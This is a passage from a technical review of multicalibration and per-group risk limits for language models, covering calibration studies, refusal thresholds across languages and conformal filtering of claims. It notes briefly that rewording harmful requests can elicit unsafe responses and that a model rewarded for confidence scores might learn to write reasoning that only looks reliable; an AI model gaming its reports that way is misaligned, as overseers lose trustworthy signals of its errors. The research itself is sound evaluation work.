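The strength of this guarantee depends on the candidates. If every candidate fails on 40% of Portuguese prompts, f may too. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wanted to neglect a group could still meet the guarantee by choosing only candidates that do badly on that group, or by leaving the group off the list of groups.

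### A limit on violations in every group

A fixed limit such as r(g) ≤ 1% is set without regard to what the candidates can achieve, so there may be no candidate that meets it. A model that refuses every prompt would always meet it, but a limit on wrongful refusals rules that model out, and it may then be impossible to meet both limits.

Suppose people ask a model legitimate questions about medicines, so every refusal is wrongful. A violation is an answer with a dangerous error. In each group, at most 10% of responses may be violations and at most 50% may be refusals. The model's answers would be dangerously wrong for 40% of questions about drug interactions, and nothing shows in advance which ones. To keep violations to 10% in this group, the model can answer at most a quarter of the questions. It must then refuse at least 75%, so no way of choosing when to refuse can meet both limits.

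In general, suppose that answers in a group are violations with probability p and that the model may refuse at most a share ρ of the questions. It must answer at least a share 1 − ρ, so it can keep violations within ε only if

p·(1 − ρ) ≤ ε

For drug interactions, the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, twice the limit.

Groups that could each meet the limits alone can also be unable to meet them together if they overlap. Suppose the two groups on the list are questions about drug doses and all questions about medicines. Half of the medicine questions are about doses and half are about interactions, and answers about doses are dangerously wrong 15% of the time.

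- For dose questions alone, the model can answer two thirds, which gives 10% violations and 33% refusals.
- For all medicine questions alone, it can answer every dose question and refuse every interaction question, which gives 7.5% violations and 50% refusals.

To satisfy both groups, the model has to refuse at least a third of the dose questions. That uses up a third of the refusals allowed for medicines as a whole, so it must answer at least a third of the interaction questions. The violation rate among all medicine questions is then at least 11.7%. A developer therefore has to check whether all the limits can be met together, not just each group's limits separately.

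The developer can avoid the conflict by replacing the two limits with a single loss, such as 10 points for each violation and 1 for each wrongful refusal. This loss adds up over prompts, so multi-group learning applies. But the developer can no longer guarantee that violations stay within 10% in every group.

### Equal error rates are a different demand

A limit caps every group's failure rate but does not require the rates to be equal. A model that fails on 0.1% of English prompts and 0.9% of Portuguese prompts meets a 1% limit in both languages. Making the model worse in English would equalize the rates without helping anyone. Rothblum and Yona note that requiring equality across many groups can lead to this outcome, or to trivial predictions.

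Equal error rates can also conflict with calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues extend their rain example to two cities. Over ten days, the daily forecast is an 80% chance of rain in city A and 20% in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the forecast on dry days was 80% in A and only 20% in B. The mayor of A might complain that the forecast drove away tourists on days that were just as sunny as those in B.

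The same would happen with a filter that blocks every response with a risk score above 50%. Suppose the scores are correct, at 80% for every response in one group and 20% for every response in another. The filter then blocks every harmless response in the first group and none in the second. Better information about individual responses could narrow the gap. Without it, equalizing the rates requires different thresholds for the two groups or less accurate scores. Earlier research had shown that calibration and equal error rates of this kind are incompatible except in special cases, such as perfect prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues favor calibration when the groups' true rates differ, but accept that equalizing errors can be right as a deliberate correction for past discrimination.

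### A limit for every prompt

The strongest guarantee is that p(x) ≤ ε for every prompt x. A developer can check this for one prompt by running the model on it many times. If 299 independent responses contain no violation, p(x) is below 1% with 95% confidence. But this result applies only to the tested prompt, and almost all future prompts will be ones that nobody has tested.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem in statistics. For example, a doctor might use data on past patients to predict that a drug will lower a new patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. Without assuming anything about how the effect depends on a patient's features, standard methods can guarantee that such ranges are right for 95% of patients on average, but the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25.

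A 95% guarantee for each individual patient is impossible in any useful form. Earlier work, which Barber and colleagues restate, proves that if no two patients have exactly the same features, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average for almost every patient. This is because the data contain nobody exactly like the new patient, so they cannot rule out a sudden jump in the drug's effect for that patient. For a language model, the equivalent of an infinitely wide range is to refuse everything. Prompts can repeat exactly, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but most are too rare to appear in any sample, which leaves the same gap in the evidence.

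Barber and colleagues prove that ignoring very small groups hardly helps. To achieve 95% accuracy in every possible group with at least 10% of patients, the ranges must be about as wide as if they had to be right for 99.5% of all patients, because 5% of 10% is 0.5%. The crude method of protecting a group by tightening the overall limit to ρ·μ(g) is therefore essentially the best available when the groups can be any sets.

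Restricting the collection of groups makes useful guarantees possible. Barber and colleagues show that their method works well if the VC dimension of the collection is far below δn/log²(n), where n is the number of held-out labelled examples and δ is the size of the smallest group that matters, as a fraction of all prompts. If a developer represents each prompt by 1,000 numbers and considers every group that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, the VC dimension is 1,001. To cover groups with at least 1% of prompts, n would then have to be well above 30 million, ignoring constants. A list of a few hundred named groups would need far fewer examples.

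The other option is to make assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several such relaxations, including a method that assumes the prediction errors come from a mixture of distributions. The most common assumption is that similar cases have similar risks, so that tested prompts provide evidence about similar untested ones. This is doubtful for language models, at least when "similar" means close in meaning. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request often turned a safe response into an unsafe one, even with the randomness setting at zero.

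### When the mix of prompts changes

Limits within groups can still hold when traffic changes, which gives them a practical advantage over a limit on the average. If separate groups cover all prompts and each group's rate is within ε, the overall rate is also within ε for any mixture of the groups, because it is a weighted average of their rates. The developer doesn't need to know each group's new share of traffic, or even that the shares have changed.

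The argument assumes that each r(g) stays the same, but r(g) can change even if the model does not. Suppose that 90% of medical prompts ask for general information, with a violation rate of 0.5%, and 10% ask about doses, with a rate of 5%. The overall rate for medical prompts is 0.95%, within a limit of 1%. If dose questions grow to 30% of medical prompts, the overall rate rises to 1.85%. Listing dose questions as a separate group would have revealed the problem, because their rate was always above the limit.

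Limits on overlapping groups give less protection. In the earlier example with four kinds of prompt, the violation rate was 4.9% overall, 16.5% for medical prompts and 12.7% for non-English ones, so all three groups meet a limit of 20%. But prompts that were both non-English and medical failed 28% of the time. If most traffic came from a hospital abroad, the overall rate could approach 28%. These limits hold for any mixture of the listed groups if each group's make-up stays as it was in testing, but they don't cover a shift towards part of a group.

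These guarantees also don't cover new kinds of prompts. Tosh and Hsu point out that multi-group learning considers only parts of the original distribution, whereas research on changing data often allows for inputs from outside it. A new jailbreak technique could therefore make a model exceed the guaranteed limit in every group at once.

### Prompts that belong to several groups

Because groups overlap, the violation rate of "prompts like this one" depends on which group the prompt is compared with. For a non-English medical prompt in the example, the rate is 4.9% among all prompts, 12.7% among non-English prompts, 16.5% among medical prompts and 28% among prompts that are both. All four figures are correct, and choosing between them is known as the reference class problem.

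Multicalibration avoids the choice by giving each response a single score and requiring the scores to be right on average in every listed group. These requirements limit the score for a given prompt but may not determine it. The correction algorithm found the figure of 28%, but it isn't guaranteed to do so when the overlap is not on the list.

Barber and colleagues take a more cautious approach and treat each case according to the worst sufficiently large group that contains it. In the example, every medical prompt would count as having a risk of 16.5%. Every member of a group then gets at least as much protection as the group needs, so the guarantee holds for all listed groups at once. However, some prompts get far more protection than they need. English medical prompts have a true risk of only 5%, but a developer who restricts responses with a risk above 10% would restrict them all. Non-English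 medical prompts still get too little protection, because their true risk is 28%.

Adding the overlap to the list fixes both errors, but the same question arises within the overlap, for instance about prompts that also mention a child. Narrower groups describe a prompt better but contain fewer labelled examples. A group with 1% of prompts has about 100 examples in a random sample of 10,000, and one with 0.05% has about five. The narrowest group contains only the prompt itself, so its rate is p(x), the figure the developer wanted, but there are no data on it unless someone has tested that exact prompt.

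## How well can failures be predicted group by group in language models?

Researchers have multicalibrated scores for language models mainly to predict factual errors, because software can check answers against an answer key. In these studies, ordinary calibration over all responses removes most of the error in the scores, and calibration within groups usually removes some of the rest. There is much less evidence on predicting unsafe responses.

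Most of the studies predict confidence, the probability that an answer is correct. A wrong answer counts as the violation, so the risk score is one minus the confidence.

### Groups from clusters and from questions

Data about people usually come with attributes such as age and sex, which can define groups. Prompts have no such labels, so Detommaso and colleagues made groups from the text itself in two ways.

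One method was to cluster the prompts. They turned each prompt into an embedding, compressed it to 20 numbers and fitted a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points. They also included the language model's initial confidence, so prompts in a cluster tended to share both a subject and a level of confidence.

The other was self-annotation, in which a language model answers yes-or-no questions about a prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous or involves mathematics. For most of their datasets, they had a model draw up 23 overlapping categories and then pick the most likely ones for each question. These groups are easier to understand than clusters, and a developer can add a new one by writing another question. But each new prompt needs extra model calls, and inaccurate annotations make the groups less reliable.

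Clusters of questions can match subjects well even though the method doesn't use subject labels. Fedorova and colleagues checked this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. One of their 39 clusters contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college ones. About 38% of questions belonged to more than one cluster.

Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, avoid overlapping groups. They repeatedly split the space of embeddings in two and calibrate each part separately, which requires no repeated corrections. They report improvements of about 10% to 40% in calibration within the parts. However, each response belongs to only one part, so the method doesn't guarantee calibration on both medical and non-English prompts unless the parts happen to follow the boundaries of those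 groups.

### How much topic groups add

Detommaso and colleagues tested their groups on six question-answering datasets with four models of up to 13 billion parameters. To get an initial confidence, they asked each model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False".

Any sensible calibration helped a great deal. On MMLU, the raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.305. The better of two methods that ignore groups reduced it to 0.228, and the best method that uses groups reduced it to 0.224. Across the six datasets, the best method that uses groups beat the best one that ignores them by 0% to 2%.

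The standard correction algorithm did worse than plain calibration on all six datasets, because it overfitted. Detommaso and colleagues made three changes to prevent this:

- Each correction covers all responses in a group with a score above or below some value, instead of only those with exactly that score. The cells are then larger, so their rates are easier to estimate.
- A correction can stretch or compress the scores in a cell as well as shift them.
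- The algorithm stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls, or when the next cell is too small.

The larger cells accounted for most of the improvement.

The benefit was clearer within subjects. The calibration error K(g) is the average squared gap between score and outcome rate. On MMLU questions about security, it was 0.149 before calibration, 0.033 with the better plain method and 0.024 with groups. In medicine, the difference between the better plain method and calibration with groups was negligible (0.0070 and 0.0064). The improved algorithm had the lowest error in 10 of the 16 subjects, and a plain method had the lowest in four.

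### Good overall calibration with bad groups

Groups made a much larger difference in a study of long answers. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people. They used a language model to split each biography into claims and check each one. They formed 77 overlapping groups from single attributes, such as being a woman, and pairs of attributes in Wikidata, an open database of facts.

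In one test, Llama wrote biographies, and the initial confidence in a claim was the share of Llama's other biographies of the same person that repeated it. After Platt scaling, the calibration error, which is measured in squared gaps, was 0.00022 overall and 0.058 in the worst group. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 points in the worst group. When Liu and Wu added group membership to Platt scaling, the worst group's gap fell to 8 points, and the overall error also fell slightly.

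Another test used Llama's rating of its own confidence on a scale of 1 to 5. Platt scaling cut the typical gap over all claims from 13 points to 1, but the gap in the worst group stayed at 26 points.

Adding groups to Platt scaling also lowered the squared error over all claims by 4% to 8%, depending on the model and the initial score. This is a bigger gain than in the question-answering study, perhaps because the Wikidata attributes predict which claims are wrong better than clusters of prompts do.

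Liu and Wu also tested a guarantee for whole biographies. A conformal method removes low-confidence claims, with the threshold set so that every remaining claim is true in a target share of biographies, such as 90%. The method hit its targets almost exactly over all biographies together, but within groups it missed them by up to about 10 percentage points on average. Methods that accounted for groups reduced these misses, though by less than they had reduced calibration error.

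These results come from two small, old models. The language model that checked the claims may also have been less accurate for some groups of people than for others, which would distort the measured differences between groups.

### Groups from the model's reasoning

Errors can also cancel within a topic. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Fedorova and colleagues used this text to find errors that don't show up when grouping by topic. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

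One example comes from MMLU questions about computer security, where the confidence scores had already been multicalibrated on topics. Among the 87 held-out responses with a confidence between 70% and 80%, the mean confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the scores looked right. But in the 34 responses where the model had seriously considered more than one answer, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% in the other 53. The mean confidence was about 76% in both sets.

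This is one of many possible combinations of topic, score and type of reasoning, so the gap is probably wider than usual. But the same pattern appeared in six MMLU topics. Among responses with an initial confidence above 90%, plain calibration gave scores that were too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not.

To form the groups, a second model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, treated several answers as plausible, withdrew an earlier claim or checked a step by another method. The table shows the mean squared error on held-out questions from MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and two sets of short-answer questions.

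| Groups used for calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All responses together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

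On the first three benchmarks, reasoning groups predicted failures better than topics did, and adding topics to them made almost no difference. Topics mattered more on PopQA, where the model answered only 21% of questions correctly.

The gain depends on which model labels the reasoning. On MMLU, adding reasoning groups cut the error by about 5% when Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning and by about 2% when the smaller Qwen3-4B did. Gemma may follow the instructions better. It may also have more factual knowledge, which would let it detect false claims in the reasoning and affect its answers. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

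Groups can also be formed with much less compute. Fedorova and colleagues used no second model and formed groups from the length of the reasoning and the frequency of expressions such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". Adding these groups to the topic groups cut the error by about 7% on MMLU but only about 1% on PopQA.

Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this method works as long as the wording correlates with errors. If developers rewarded a model for high confidence scores, it might learn to write reasoning that looks reliable, which could weaken the correlation, so Fedorova and colleagues keep the scores out of training. A response's reasoning groups are also unknown until the model has reasoned, so a developer can use them to hold back a response but not to send a prompt to a safer model in advance.

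### Groups that matter and groups that only help

A developer can have two reasons for adding a group to the list. Fedorova and colleagues call a group externally important if calibration within it is a requirement in itself, as it might be for medical questions. A group is internally important if it reveals errors in the score that the existing groups don't reveal. For example, nobody needs a guarantee for "responses whose reasoning considers two answers", but adding this group can make the scores for medical questions more accurate.

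The definition of internal importance uses the correction algorithm, which always makes the most valuable correction first. New groups are internally important if, at some step, correcting the score on one of them would be more valuable than correcting it on any existing group, or if the finished score is still outside the tolerance on one of them.

Only internally important groups can lower the final error, but they can also raise it. In one example, three equally common cases have true rates of 100%, 0% and 60%, and initial scores of 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only group contains the first two cases, the algorithm corrects both exactly and leaves the third at 20%. If "everyone" is added as a group, the most valuable correction is to raise both cases that score 20% to 80%, their average true rate. All three cases then score 80%, and with a tolerance of 0.2 the algorithm stops. The mean squared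 distance from the true rates is 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group. A smaller tolerance would not bring the error back down to 0.05, because no group separates the first case from the second once their scores are equal.

A developer should therefore keep internally important groups only if they lower the error on held-out data, and check whether the score is calibrated within each externally important group.

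By that second test, reasoning groups did little harm on the question-answering benchmarks. When Fedorova and colleagues added them to topics, the calibration error in the worst topic went from 0.031 to 0.030 on MMLU and from 0.046 to 0.066 on TriviaQA. Differences of this size could easily be noise, because a topic with 1% of the MMLU test questions has only about 41 responses. If those are spread over ten score levels, chance alone produces an error of roughly 0.03.

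Reasoning groups can partly replace topic groups. Compared with plain calibration, they reduced the worst-topic error on MMLU from 0.061 to 0.029 without using topic information. On PopQA they reduced it from 0.436 to 0.192, but topic groups reduced it to 0.090. If a developer needs a guarantee for a topic, that topic should still be one of the groups.

### Applying the scores to new kinds of questions

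Calibration fitted to one mix of questions can make confidence scores less accurate on another. Fedorova and colleagues fitted calibration on each of their four benchmarks and applied it to the other three. Scores calibrated by topic on PopQA had a squared error of 0.432 on MMLU, compared with 0.233 for the raw scores. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of those in PopQA, so the corrections fitted on PopQA lowered its confidence far too much on MMLU.

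Scores calibrated only on reasoning groups had an error of 0.240 in the same test. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduced the error in all 12 combinations of benchmarks, and using reasoning groups alone reduced it further in 11. One likely reason is that expressing uncertainty means much the same thing in any subject, whereas clusters of trivia questions may not fit an academic test.

### Is calibration within groups worth the trouble?

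*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence that multicalibration is often unnecessary. It reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on tabular, image and text datasets, with 10 to 20 groups per dataset. On the tabular datasets, models that were well calibrated overall, such as simple neural networks and logistic regression, tended to be well calibrated within the groups too. Multicalibration improved calibration in these models' worst group by at most about 1 percentage point on four of the five tabular datasets, and by 3 to 7 points on the fifth, which contained mortgage data.

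Larger image and text models gained more from multicalibration. The original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For a network that classified Amazon reviews, it reduced this error from 9.4 points to 4.7, while isotonic regression, a simpler method, reduced it only to 7.8.

In the experiment closest to safety, plain calibration reduced the worst group's error more than multicalibration did. A small language model, DistilBERT, detected toxic online comments, which were grouped by the identities they mentioned, such as "Muslim" or "Black". The worst group's error was 6.0 points before correction, 4.3 after either of two multicalibration algorithms and 3.2 after isotonic regression, a plain calibration method. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying plain calibration first and checking whether the worst group's error is already low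 enough. Plain calibration is fast and has no settings to tune, whereas finding settings that worked for multicalibration took hours.

The results for Qwen3-8B partly support this advice. Its raw confidence was poorly calibrated, and plain calibration accounted for 65% to 86% of the total reduction in squared error on the four benchmarks. But using groups still reduced the remaining error, and on MMLU-Pro, topics and reasoning together cut it by about a quarter.

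The biographies are a clearer exception, because plain calibration nearly eliminated the overall error but still left a gap of more than 20 points in the worst group. The difference may arise because Hansen and colleagues trained each model to predict the outcome itself, often from data that included the group attributes, so ordinary training could correct many of the errors within groups. A language model's confidence in its own claims usually hasn't been trained this way.

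*Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025) also found a benefit from using groups. It tested scores for code written by recent models, including Qwen3 Coder and GPT-OSS. Calibrating the scores within groups (multicalibration) raised the skill score, a measure of predictive accuracy, by up to 0.37 compared with ordinary calibration.

The other result comes from Meta, where Tax and colleagues used MCGrad to improve models that had already been through Platt scaling. In the round with 65 models, MCGrad also made 79.3% of them better at ranking positive cases above negative ones. A single rising correction curve cannot change the ranking, so this improvement must have come from the additional features. However, these models did not score language-model outputs.

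### From wrong answers to unsafe ones

A score that predicts factual errors may be a poor predictor of unsafe responses, since accurate instructions for making a weapon are correct but unsafe. Similarly, code can work and still be vulnerable to attack. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier research on confidence tested general tasks or whether code worked, not whether it was secure.

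Fedorova and colleagues ran one test on safety, using 15,461 requests and responses from BeaverTails, a dataset of responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B judged the safety of these responses but did not write them, and the groups were based on its reasoning about each judgment. The test therefore shows how well a judge's errors can be predicted, not how well a model's reasoning predicts that its own answer will be harmful.

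Calibration on topics gave a squared error of 0.107, and adding the ten original reasoning questions lowered it only to 0.106. Adding five more questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning described a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102, about 5% below topics alone. But the calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106, which raises the typical gap from 26 points to 33. The margins of error are wide enough that this rise may be due to chance. Still, a developer with a limit for every topic would care more about the error in the worst topic than about the overall gain. The test also had no plain-calibration baseline, so it doesn't show how much the topic groups contributed.

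Existing safety classifiers could be much better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between their scores and the actual rates on seven datasets. Among the established models it tested, the gap ranged from 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 to 25.8 for a small version of Granite Guardian. In experiments by Hansen and colleagues, scores this far off improved the most, although plain calibration might fix much of the problem.

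Differences between languages are a stronger reason to use groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) studied the detection of implicit hate speech in eleven languages. When one classifier was used with the same threshold in every language, its calibration in each language determined whether it mostly missed hateful text or mostly flagged harmless text. Calibrating separately for each language should reduce this imbalance.

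Calibration would help less with a small guard model in the same study, whose scores barely separated hateful from harmless text. Its accuracy at ranking hateful text above harmless text was between 0.54 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. After calibration, most of its scores would be close to the average rate of hateful text in the language. Those scores would be accurate but not much use for deciding which text to block.

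Scores are also harder to calibrate within groups when violations are rare. Qwen3-8B got 17% of the MMLU questions wrong, so a topic with 2% of the 4,126 test questions contains about 14 errors. If the violation rate were 1%, it would contain about one violation, and finding 14 would take about 17 times as many labelled responses. Developers can collect violations faster by choosing risky prompts, but the scores are then calibrated for those prompts rather than for ordinary traffic.

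Safety labels are also more disputed than answers to trivia questions. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), two people labelled 300 responses to Bengali prompts. Their agreement on safe versus unsafe was 0.586, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If half the responses were unsafe, the two would have disagreed on about a fifth of the 300. With four levels of severity, agreement fell to 0.286. Fedorova and colleagues removed responses with inconsistent labels from their safety test, so their results probably leave out many of the hardest cases.

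Calibrating a score makes it match the labels, including their mistakes. Suppose 2% of the responses in a group are violations, and a judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses. The judge then labels 6.7% of the group as violations, so a perfectly multicalibrated score would average 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If the judge makes more of these mistakes in one language than in another, the score will show a difference in risk that does not exist. More labels from the same judge would not correct this, so a developer would need people to check a sample of the judge's labels in each group.

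## Can predicted risk be used to limit failures in every group?

An accurate risk score limits violations only if a developer acts on it, most simply by releasing a response only when its score is at or below a threshold t. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal, an answer from a safer model or a referral to a person. If the score is multicalibrated, this rule limits the violation rate in every listed group, but the limit is weak for groups with few released responses.

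### From a score to a limit

For a group g, let m be its released mass, the share of all responses that belong to g and score at most t. For each score v, let w(v) be the share of all responses that belong to g and have that score, and let u(v) be the violation rate among them. If the multicalibration error, as measured in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, is at most ε, then the sum of w(v)·|u(v) − v| over all scores is at most ε for every listed group.

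As a share of all responses, the group's released violations are the sum of w(v)·u(v) over scores up to t. Each u(v) is at most v + |u(v) − v|, and no released response scores above t, so

Σ w(v)·u(v) ≤ Σ w(v)·v + Σ w(v)·|u(v) − v| ≤ t·m + ε

Dividing by m gives the limit:

violation rate among the group's released responses ≤ t + ε/m

With t = 2% and ε = 0.001, the limit is 4% for a group with a released mass of 5% and 12% for one with a released mass of 1%. For a released mass of 0.05%, the formula gives 202%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit.

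Because m counts only released responses, a stricter threshold can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a group makes up 5% of responses, and all of them score 2% or less, but only a fifth score 1% or less. Lowering t from 2% to 1% shrinks m from 5% to 1% and raises the limit on the group's violation rate from 4% to 11%. The true rate may well fall, but the score's accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will.

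The formula is also pessimistic because it assumes that every released response scores exactly t and that all of the score's error comes from underestimating risk below the threshold.

Achieving an error of 0.001 takes about a billion labelled responses at the worst-case rate of ε⁻³. If the groups are 20 languages that don't overlap, it takes about 20 million.

### The medical and non-English example

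In the example with medical and non-English prompts, the correction algorithm's final score was 28% for non-English medical prompts and 5% or less for all others. A threshold of 10% therefore withholds every response to a non-English medical prompt and releases all other responses.

| Group | Violation rate with no filter | Violation rate among released responses | Share of prompts unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
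| All prompts | 4.9% | 2.3% | 10% |
| Medical | 16.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Non-English | 12.7% | 5% | 33% |

The same threshold does much worse with the other scores from that example. With the uniform score of 4.9%, the filter would let every prompt through. The multiaccurate score was above 10% for all medical prompts, so the filter would leave them all unanswered, although the English ones fail only 5% of the time.

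Even with the multicalibrated score, 72% of the responses the filter withholds are harmless, or about 2.6 for every violation it prevents. If the score could distinguish between individual responses to non-English medical prompts, the filter would let many of these harmless responses through.

### Who goes without an answer

People who ask medical questions in a language other than English get no answers, while those who ask in English are unaffected. The violation rate for medical prompts fell to 5% only because the remaining answers are all to English prompts, for which the rate was already 5%. A developer who reports violation rates by group should therefore also report the share of prompts that go unanswered, both for each group and for overlaps between groups, such as medical prompts in languages other than English.

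Real systems show a similar pattern. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that answer a request automatically only if the model is at least 90% confident, and send the rest to a person. Three models, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, classified 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, such as asking for the time, in each of 51 languages. OpenAI's model reached 90% confidence on 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

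Some of this gap is appropriate, because the models are less accurate in most other languages. But 32% of all Swahili requests went to a person even though OpenAI's model had the right answer, compared with 22% of all English requests. When a model classified a request correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

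The usual checks would miss this because no language had an error rate above 8.2% among the requests that passed, and the overall calibration error for OpenAI's model did not differ detectably between English and any other language.

Separate thresholds did not remove the gap either. When Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to the same 5% error rate, the models still handled 17 to 19 percentage points more requests in English than in other languages on average, probably because confidence separates right from wrong answers less well in those languages. Translating requests into English first nearly closed the gap at the 90% threshold, but English stayed ahead when every language had the same error target.

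These were simple classification tasks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to safety filters. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a classifier withhold its answer when unsure generally raised its average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups. Withholding worked well for models that were already equally accurate in every group.

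### Choosing thresholds from labelled responses

A developer who only needs a safe threshold can skip multicalibration and measure how often released responses fail in each group. As with a single prompt, 299 released responses without a violation show with 95% confidence that a group's failure rate is below 1%. Showing this for 20 groups at once, with 95% confidence overall, takes 597 responses without a violation per group. The number needed per group grows slowly as groups are added, so covering many groups is fairly practical if each has enough labelled responses.

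Salem and colleagues use this idea for models that can decline to answer multiple-choice questions. They arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, broad categories below and narrower ones, such as difficult questions in one subject, at the bottom. For each group, they try 100 uncertainty cut-offs and keep the most permissive one whose error rate, including a margin for chance, is within the budget. For each question, the method starts with the narrowest group that contains it. If the model's uncertainty exceeds that group's cut-off, or the group has none, the method tries the next group up.

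On a set of school science questions, two of the three models stayed within the budget in all 500 trials, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions than with a single global cut-off. On a harder test, the same method made one of these two models decline every question, and the other went slightly over the budget.

When a developer tries many cut-offs, the most permissive one that passes may have passed by luck. Salem and colleagues adjust their margin for the number of groups but not for the 100 cut-offs. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this kind of selection can matter, by constructing a case where another published rule for choosing a cut-off fails to meet its guarantee even though all its assumptions hold. The rule may still work on most real data. A developer can avoid the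 problem by choosing the cut-off on one set of labelled responses and checking it on another.

Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds to a 5% error rate without any margin for chance, and the error rate on new requests exceeded 5% in about half of all cases. A stricter statistical test could certify a threshold in more than half of cases for only two of the three models, and only when each language had at least 300 labels.

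### Removing doubtful claims

Withholding a whole response is a blunt remedy when only one sentence is wrong. Conformal filtering instead deletes the claims most likely to be false. The basic version works as follows:

1. Split each labelled response into separate claims, and give each claim a confidence score.
2. For each response, find the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim. If its claims score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and only the third is false, the cut-off has to be just above 0.6.
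3. Sort these cut-offs. With 99 labelled responses and a target of 90%, use the 90th smallest.

A new response of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering. This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then has to delete more claims to meet the target.

This guarantee holds on average over all prompts. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends it to overlapping groups. The method sets a prompt's cut-off by adding up one amount for each group the prompt belongs to, and fits these amounts by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of the mean. If the cut-off includes a small random element, the filtered responses meet the target exactly in every group, averaged over possible sets of labelled data.

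Cherian and colleagues tested this on short biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo, grouped by how often people viewed each subject's Wikipedia page. The group method was accurate at every level of popularity, while a single cut-off was not. It did this by deleting more claims about obscure people, so the topics the model had learned least about again lost the most content. The confidence scores were also so weak that the researchers allowed up to three false claims per biography. A limit of zero would have forced the filter to delete much more.

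Heavy deletion is the main practical problem. On medical questions with a 90% target, a standard confidence score kept only 24% of claims on average. Learning a better combination of scores raised this to 39%. Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary between questions so that most answers keep at least 70% of their claims. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% target would have deleted nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. The user sees the lower figure, which is accurate, but a developer who has promised 90% in every group can't use this option.

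Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, keep the target fixed and lose fewer claims. Earlier methods set the cut-off by the false claim with the highest confidence. Noh and colleagues instead multiply the claims' probabilities to estimate the chance that everything left in the answer is true. They take these probabilities from three large language models and calculate a separate cut-off for each group. The table shows the share of claims each method kept on medical questions.

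| Target share of answers with no false claims | Single cut-off | Cherian and colleagues, fixed target | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

The target was for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. Among the answers most likely to contain them, the single cut-off achieved 73% and the new method achieved 80%. Some of the improvement probably comes from using three models to score the claims, since better scores alone raised the share of claims kept. The groups in this method can't overlap, unlike those of Cherian and colleagues.

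Small groups remain a problem. If a group has its own cut-off but too few labelled responses, the filter has to delete everything. A 90% target needs at least 9 labelled responses, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

Cherian and colleagues point out that the same method could limit other faults, such as toxic content. The proof requires that deleting a claim never makes a response worse, which is true when counting false claims but not always true of harm. If an answer about a medicine gives a dose and warns against combining it with alcohol, deleting the warning makes the answer more dangerous. Individually harmless steps can also add up to harmful instructions, and scoring each claim separately could miss this.

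### Editing the output distribution

Filters act on a finished response. Zhang and colleagues instead edit the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. Let A be a group of prompts, such as those that refer to a woman, and let U be a set of words, such as professions stereotyped as male. The aim is that a word from U should be about as likely after prompts in A as after prompts in general:

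Pr(x in A) · |Pr(word in U given x in A) − Pr(word in U)| ≤ α, for every listed A and U

The algorithm starts from the model's own probabilities and repeats three steps:

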